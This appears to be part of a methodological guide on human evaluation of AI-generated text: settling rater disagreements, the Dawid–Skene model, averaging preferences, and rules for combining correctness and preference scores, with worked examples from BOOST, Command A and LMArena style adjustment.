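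Discussion lets a rater who has noticed an error point it out to one who hasn't. In the earlier stages of *SafeTutors*, two annotators discussed their disagreements, and a senior researcher decided only if they still couldn't agree. A second look can also overturn a majority. In *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026), three AI readers classified administrative texts as research, not research or unclear. The 152 texts on which they split went to adjudication, which produced a unanimous decision each time. Of the 84 texts that only one reader had first called research, 46 ended up with that label. Among people, though, a confident or senior rater may win a discussion without being right.

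An *expert adjudicator* can bring knowledge the first raters lack. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a study of AI answers about patients with a blood cancer, a senior haematologist saw both raters' answers, evidence and comments side by side before deciding. Some disagreements were harmless because both raters were right but had given different amounts of detail. But an adjudicator who sees the earlier answers is no longer independent, so the formula for three independent raters doesn't apply.

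The *Dawid–Skene model*, which Dawid and Skene proposed in 1979, gives more weight to raters who seem more reliable. It works in four steps:

1. Give each text a provisional label, such as the majority answer.
2. Use these labels to estimate how often each rater gives each answer when a given label is correct. One rater might miss half of all mistakes, for example, but never mark a correct sentence as wrong.
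3. Use these estimates to recalculate how probable each label is for each text.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

Suppose the model estimates that one rater is right 90% of the time, that two others are each right 60% of the time, and that half of all texts contain a mistake. The first rater reports a mistake in a text and the other two don't. The first rater's answer gives odds of 9 to 1 that there is a mistake, and the other two answers together give odds of 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1, that there isn't. Dividing 9 by 2.25 gives combined odds of 4 to 1 that there is a mistake, so the model marks the text as containing one even though most of the raters reported none.

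The Dawid–Skene model needs many answers from each rater to estimate that rater's reliability well, and its basic form assumes that raters err independently. If most raters miss the same kind of error, the model will treat the few who notice it as unreliable. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), a survey of how researchers label data, notes that such models can beat majority voting but that majority voting is often hard to improve on. Of the publications it covers, 68 used majority voting and only two used Dawid–Skene.

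If two raters disagree about "A man bit a dog" because they are applying different standards, a third rating would only show which standard the third rater used. Evaluators should instead revise the instructions so that everyone applies the same standard.

### Methods that suit taste

Most of these methods work badly for preference. Discussion can lead two raters to agree on a preference that neither held beforehand, and an expert's taste may differ from the audience's. The Dawid–Skene model would treat someone with unusual taste as an unreliable rater and give their votes less weight.

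*Averaging* preserves the balance of opinion. If 60% of people prefer A on every pair, the average share of votes for A stays at about 60% however many people vote. Boubdir and colleagues averaged the votes of up to ten people on each pair and declared a tie when the result was close. They set the threshold at 0.1 or 0.2, depending on the models being compared, after seeing how much the raters disagreed. Fixing the threshold beforehand would be safer, since it affects how many pairs count as wins.

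An average can still hide disagreement. Three people who all answer "same" produce the same average as one who prefers A, one who prefers B and one who answers "same". To tell these cases apart, evaluators need to keep the distribution of answers, meaning how many people gave each one. Estimating a distribution well takes more than two or three raters per pair, so if the aim is to find out which texts divide people, it may be better to collect ten answers on each of 100 pairs than two on each of 500.

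Keeping the distribution of ratings also matters when others use the data for training or to test AI judges. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, an AI judge picked a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs on which people were divided, about as often as in pairs with a clear human favourite (73%). Ordinary reward models, trained to give each response a single score, were no better than chance at identifying the divided pairs. Models that predicted a range of scores did better. Given one divided pair and one on which people agreed, the best of these models identified the divided one about 62% of the time in MultiPref and 65% in HelpSteer2, where guessing would give 50%.

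### What a paper should report

In the survey of labelling practice, 46% of the publications where adjudication applied reported their adjudication method unclearly or not at all. A reader needs to know who the third rater was, whether they saw the earlier answers, and what happened if all three raters differed.

The most useful figures are the agreement between the first two raters and the share of texts that went to a third. Researchers should measure agreement before adjudication, because afterwards each text has only one label. They should also correct it for chance. In Cecil and Freedman's study, the first raters agreed on about 85% of judgements, but their alpha was only 0.15 because nearly everyone marked nearly every section as free of errors.

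*Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026), a study of step-by-step reasoning by AI, is a good model for reporting agreement. It reports that two annotators agreed on 95.0% to 99.9% of their yes-or-no labels, gives alphas with margins of error, and reports that 31.7% of responses went to another annotator. This share is high because each response contained many steps, and a disagreement about any one of them sent the whole response to adjudication.

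When a question has two possible answers, readers can use the share of disagreements to check a paper's claims. If the first two raters differed on the correctness of 42% of texts, then 2p(1 − p) = 0.42, where p is the probability that a rater is right. This gives p = 0.7, assuming raters are independent, equally accurate and better than chance. For preference, the same 42% would fit a 70–30 split of taste on every pair. A study that asks both questions should therefore report the share of disagreements separately for each. Publishing every rater's individual answers, as the survey recommends, would also let readers apply a different rule for settling disagreements and see whether the winner changes.

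## Ways to combine and report the two judgements

An evaluation can have a different winner on each judgement even after a third rater settles every disagreement between the other two, as happened in the BOOST study. Anyone who has to choose one system then needs a rule for combining the results, and reasonable rules lead to different choices.

### Five rules applied to ChatGPT and BOOST

On the CSK-PN test set, ChatGPT averaged 3.49 for commonsense and 2.95 for liking, while the few-shot version of BOOST averaged 3.38 and 3.18. The table shows the results of applying five rules to these averages.

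| Rule | Outcome | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Report both results separately | ChatGPT leads on commonsense, BOOST on liking | Readers know how much each quality matters to them |
| Require a minimum for commonsense, then rank by liking | BOOST if the minimum is 3.3, ChatGPT if it is 3.45 | Extra commonsense above the minimum has no value |
| Rank by commonsense, and use liking to break ties | ChatGPT | No amount of liking makes up for a deficit in commonsense |
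| Take a weighted average | BOOST with equal weights, ChatGPT if commonsense has more than about 68% of the weight | A point on one scale is worth a fixed number of points on the other |
| Remove the effect of style from liking | Averages alone can't show it | Style is separable from substance and shouldn't count |

Reporting both results can narrow the choice of system even though it doesn't identify an overall winner. Tian and colleagues rated eight systems on CSK-PN, and five scored below few-shot BOOST on both commonsense and liking. Someone who cares only about these two judgements can rule out those five without deciding which judgement matters more.

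With a *minimum*, the outcome depends on where the evaluator sets it. Both systems pass a minimum of 3.3, so BOOST wins because it is better liked. Only ChatGPT passes a minimum of 3.45, so liking has no influence. A system can also pass a minimum for the average despite serious failures. If it writes 95 flawless sentences that score 4 and five nonsensical ones that score 1, it averages 3.85, which passes either minimum. An evaluator who worries about rare failures should apply the minimum to each text and count how many fail.

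Tian and colleagues used a strict requirement of this kind in training. One version of BOOST multiplied the automatic commonsense score by 1 if a sentence contained all the required words and by 0 if it didn't. With GPT-2 as the base model, the CommonGen sentences included 96.1% of the required words, up from 90.9% with training on the commonsense score alone. The human commonsense rating fell slightly, from 2.64 to 2.54.

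Breaking ties by overall preference rarely changes a comparison of averages, because two averages are rarely identical. Ties are more common when raters compare single pairs. In the 100 direct comparisons, ChatGPT won 53 pairs on commonsense and 17 were tied, so it would still win 53 to 47 if BOOST won every tie-break.

Evaluators could treat small differences between averages as ties, since a gap of 0.11 may be partly chance, but this can produce a circular ranking. Another version of BOOST, whose base model had some extra training on CommonGen, scored 3.41 for commonsense and 3.16 for liking. Suppose a commonsense gap of up to 0.1 counts as a tie, and liking decides ties. ChatGPT then beats few-shot BOOST on commonsense, few-shot BOOST beats the other version on liking, and the other version beats ChatGPT on liking, so no system ranks first.

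For the *weighted average*, let w be the weight of commonsense and 1 − w the weight of liking. ChatGPT wins if its lead in commonsense counts for more than its deficit in liking:

0.11w > 0.23(1 − w), or w > 0.23 / 0.34 ≈ 0.68

With equal weights, BOOST wins by 3.28 to 3.22. If commonsense has 80% of the weight, ChatGPT wins by 3.38 to 3.34.

### Why adding the two scales is questionable

The commonsense and liking scales both run from 1 to 4, but nothing in the questionnaire makes their steps equal. Moving from 2 to 3 means going from noticeable mistakes to something a bit strange on the commonsense scale, and from *somewhat* to *good* on the liking scale.

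Adding the scores also counts commonsense twice, because the instructions encouraged raters to consider it when they rated how much they liked a sentence. Suppose each extra point of commonsense raises the liking score by half a point. An equally weighted average then counts that point once directly and another half through liking, so commonsense has 60% of the effective weight and everything else people like about a sentence has 40%.

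Rescaling the scores creates another problem, because the choice between ChatGPT and BOOST could then depend on whether the evaluation includes a third system that nobody would choose. An evaluator might rescale the scores on each question so that the lowest-rated of the eight systems gets 0 and the highest-rated gets 1. ChatGPT would then rank above BOOST only if commonsense had more than 78.4% of the weight. Without A\*esque, the earlier method with the lowest commonsense rating, that threshold would fall to 72.5%.

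A weighted average is easier to defend if the weights come from outside the experiment. A publisher might know, for example, how many readers complain about mistakes and how many stop reading because they are bored. Without such information, the evaluator should at least report the weight at which the winner changes, which is 68% here.

### Putting correctness first

Evaluators can put a rule for combining the two judgements in the raters' instructions instead of applying it to the results. Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, which tested whether misleading hints cause AI models to give wrong answers. To check their automatic scoring, they asked people with science or engineering degrees to compare 1,500 pairs of responses while seeing the right answer. The instructions put correctness first, and raters could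 consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only if the responses were otherwise tied.

Raters still called 36.5% of the pairs ties. On the four measures that involved one response from each model, their verdicts matched the automatic scores at least 97% of the time. Those scores ignore style, so raters evidently seldom used style to break ties, although the instructions allowed it. Having the right answer probably made correctness much easier to judge than in most evaluations. Only one person judged each pair, so the audit doesn't show how much raters would agree.

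Tie-breaks can also decide most of the result. Cohere's *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a language model for businesses, describes a test in which a panel of AI judges picks the safer of two responses. If both are equally safe, the judges go by quality, so the better-written or more useful one can win. When Cohere measured safety separately, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave safe responses to 80.0% of risky prompts and Command A to 70.4%. Yet Claude won only 26.4% of the direct comparisons with Command A.

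Cohere explains that Claude often refused in general terms while Command A engaged with the question, so Command A could win on quality when both responses were safe. The tie-break worked as Cohere intended, but a reader who saw only the "relative safety" result might conclude that Command A was the safer model. Evaluators who use a tie-break should report how many comparisons it decided.

In Cohere's human evaluation, annotators first scored each of two responses from 1 (flawed) to 5 (perfect), could mark common faults, and then said which response they preferred. The scores are useful because the preferred response may still be bad. But scoring first could influence the choice, since an annotator who has just given one response a 4 and the other a 3 may feel obliged to choose the one with the higher score.

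To avoid naming a bad response the winner, Sun and colleagues let raters mark both responses as bad or impossible to judge. Raters did so for 14.4% of the pairs where the question came with a misleading hint. If raters could choose only "A", "B" or "same", two wrong answers would look like an ordinary tie.

### Combining the judgements in training

Developers usually need one number or one preferred response for each training example, so they have to combine the two judgements at some stage. Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) left the combining to the raters in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*. They asked which of two generated CommonGen sentences people preferred "with respect to commonsense/fluency". Three crowdworkers judged each of 417 pairs, and their agreement was low (an alpha of 0.28).

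The researchers trained a reward model on the majority choices, then used it to train a sentence generator. They compared this generator with one trained to score well on METEOR, an automatic measure of how closely a sentence matches reference sentences. People preferred the generator trained on human choices in 682 cases and the other in 587, or 54% to 46%. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so even a small set of noisy judgements was useful. But the question combined two criteria, so the result doesn't show whether the sentences made more sense, read more smoothly or both.

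Developers can check whether computer code is correct by running it. Cohere used both test results and human preferences to train Command A to write code. A program received a reward equal to the share of tests it passed, from 0 to 1, and a response without valid code received −1.0. People also compared pairs of programs, judging qualities that the tests couldn't measure, such as clear documentation and adherence to the usual conventions. According to Cohere, the combination made the code more accurate and reduced the time people spent editing programs that worked but were awkward.

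Sun and colleagues used checkable correctness to decide which response was preferred. They found questions that a model answered correctly on its own but wrongly when given a misleading hint. They trained the model to favour a correct response over its own wrong one, using direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of responses without a separate reward model. They repeated each pair with a misleading hint, with a correct hint, with irrelevant information and with nothing added, so that the model wouldn't learn to ignore hints.

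Misleading hints overturned 35.0% of the correct answers given by Qwen3-4B, a small open model, before training and 16.3% afterwards. Accuracy in the other three conditions stayed the same or rose slightly. This approach avoids rewarding persuasive mistakes, but it needs questions with known answers and can't teach a model which of two correct responses people would rather read.

### Removing style from preference votes

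Most questions on the voting site LMArena have no correct answer. LMSYS (2024), the group that founded the site, therefore introduced a way to estimate how models would rank if their responses had the same style. As Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, the method adds terms for style to the Bradley–Terry model, which turns wins and losses into scores:

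log-odds that A wins = (sA − sB) + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + …

Here sA and sB are the models' scores. Each z measures a difference in style between the two responses, and each g measures how strongly that difference affects the vote. The regression estimates the scores and style effects together from many votes. The style differences in the original version were in length and in the numbers of headings, lists and pieces of bold text.

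For length, z starts from the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum. For responses of 40 and 20 tokens, this is 20/60, or 0.33. For responses of 520 and 500 tokens, which also differ by 20 tokens, it is only 20/1,020, or 0.02.

Suppose that A beats B in 60% of votes, which is a log-odds of 0.41. If the regression attributes 0.24 of this to A's longer responses, A's adjusted lead is 0.17. This corresponds to an expected win rate of about 54% for A if their responses were equally long.

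After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time in the 2024 rankings, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had by far the largest effect. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a 2025 extension by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added emoji and emotional tone. The coefficient for length was 0.238, about eight times the largest formatting coefficient. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time, although that figure doesn't account for other differences between the responses.

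Other evaluators have made similar adjustments. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrected an AI judge's preferences for length, and LMArena later adopted its method. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a 2025 leaderboard that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. Loading time isn't a quality of the text, so adjusting for it is easier to justify than adjusting for length. Li and colleagues point out that a response may be longer because it explains its reasoning, which could also make it better. Removing the effect of length would then remove some of the credit for a good explanation.

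Using regression to adjust preference scores for response length and headings does not make them a measure of correctness. If users miss an error in a confident response, their preference won't reflect it even after the adjustment. The adjusted score also still includes humour, helpfulness and every other quality that the regression leaves out.

The same limits would apply to the BOOST comparisons. People preferred BOOST in 47 pairs and ChatGPT in 28, which gives BOOST a lead of 0.52 in log-odds, excluding ties. Adjusting for style would reverse the result only if style accounted for more than that lead. Single sentences have no headings or lists, so the evaluator would need to measure a feature such as vividness, which readers may consider part of what makes a sentence good.

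### Which rule suits which use

For medical answers, a minimum standard of correctness for each response works best. A clear, kind explanation can't make up for a dangerous dose, so people with medical knowledge should check the facts before anyone compares style. Preference matters a great deal among the answers that pass, because patients are more likely to follow advice that is easy to understand. Averaging the two judgements would be dangerous, and so would using preference only to break ties in correctness, because a tiny advantage in accuracy would then outweigh a large advantage in clarity.

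Stories should be ranked by preference first. Readers may want a dragon or a narrator who lies, and a strict commonsense score would penalise both. Ranking by correctness first could also put an excellent story below a dull one because of one misplaced detail. A low minimum score for correctness can exclude text that is impossible to follow, and a separate consistency rating can help the writer find mistakes.

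For search results, it makes sense to put correctness first and use preference to break ties. Someone looking up a train time needs the right time above all, and many responses will give it, so layout and brevity can decide between them. Requests for holiday ideas will produce more ties on correctness, so preference will decide more comparisons under the same rule. Evaluators should check the sources themselves, since users may vote for an answer without opening its links.

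Weighted averages suit work in which small mistakes are easy to fix, such as a first draft of an advertisement, where an editor can accept a minor error in exchange for a better idea. Style adjustment is most useful as a second analysis of a large set of votes, especially when one company's models write much longer responses than another's.

### The case against a single score

A single score doesn't show why one model did better than another. Command A's final stage of training, which Cohere calls polishing, aimed to improve its style and fit with human preferences. On coding prompts, it raised the model's win rate against GPT-4o from 30.0% to 46.8%. Polishing also recovered some abilities that had declined when Cohere merged several specialised models. A programmer therefore can't tell from the win rate alone how much of the gain came from code that worked better and how much from code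 that people found more pleasant to read. Separate ratings of correctness could help distinguish the two.

A prominent score also gives developers a reason to optimize for the score itself. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that some companies tested models privately on LMArena and disclosed only selected results. It also reports large differences in access to the site's data, which could help some developers fit their models to its voters' preferences. A separate correctness score wouldn't prevent this, but it would make it easier to notice when a model had become more popular without becoming more accurate.

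The strongest argument for a single score is that people have to make decisions. A company can release only one default model, and a training method may need one reward. The company can choose a rule for combining the two judgements and still publish both, so that someone with different priorities can choose another model.

The evaluator should fix the rule before seeing the results. Otherwise, in the CSK-PN example, a supporter of BOOST could choose equal weights, a supporter of ChatGPT could choose a minimum of 3.45, and both could make their choice sound reasonable.

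### What to publish

*HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) provides a standard form for describing a human evaluation. Belz and Thomson recommend completing it before the experiment, as part of a public record of the plan, and updating it later if necessary. One section, completed separately for each criterion, covers the exact question, the possible answers, how answers become results, and how far raters agreed with one another and with themselves.

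Evaluators should publish the exact questions and the order in which raters answered them. HEDS has no separate entry for the order, but it includes a request for a copy of the interface, which may show the order.

The *tie rule*, which is how an evaluator counts ties, can change a win rate considerably. BOOST won 47 preference comparisons, lost 28 and tied 25. Its win rate is 47% if ties count as losses, 59.5% if each counts as half a win, and 62.7% if they are left out. Cohere publishes its formula, which counts each tie as half a win. Readers can calculate all three rates if evaluators publish the numbers of wins, losses and ties.

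*Agreement* needs a separate figure for each question, from before any third rater settled the disagreements.

Finally, evaluators should publish a joint table that shows both judgements for each pair. The BOOST study left this table out. HEDS doesn't require one, because it treats each criterion separately.
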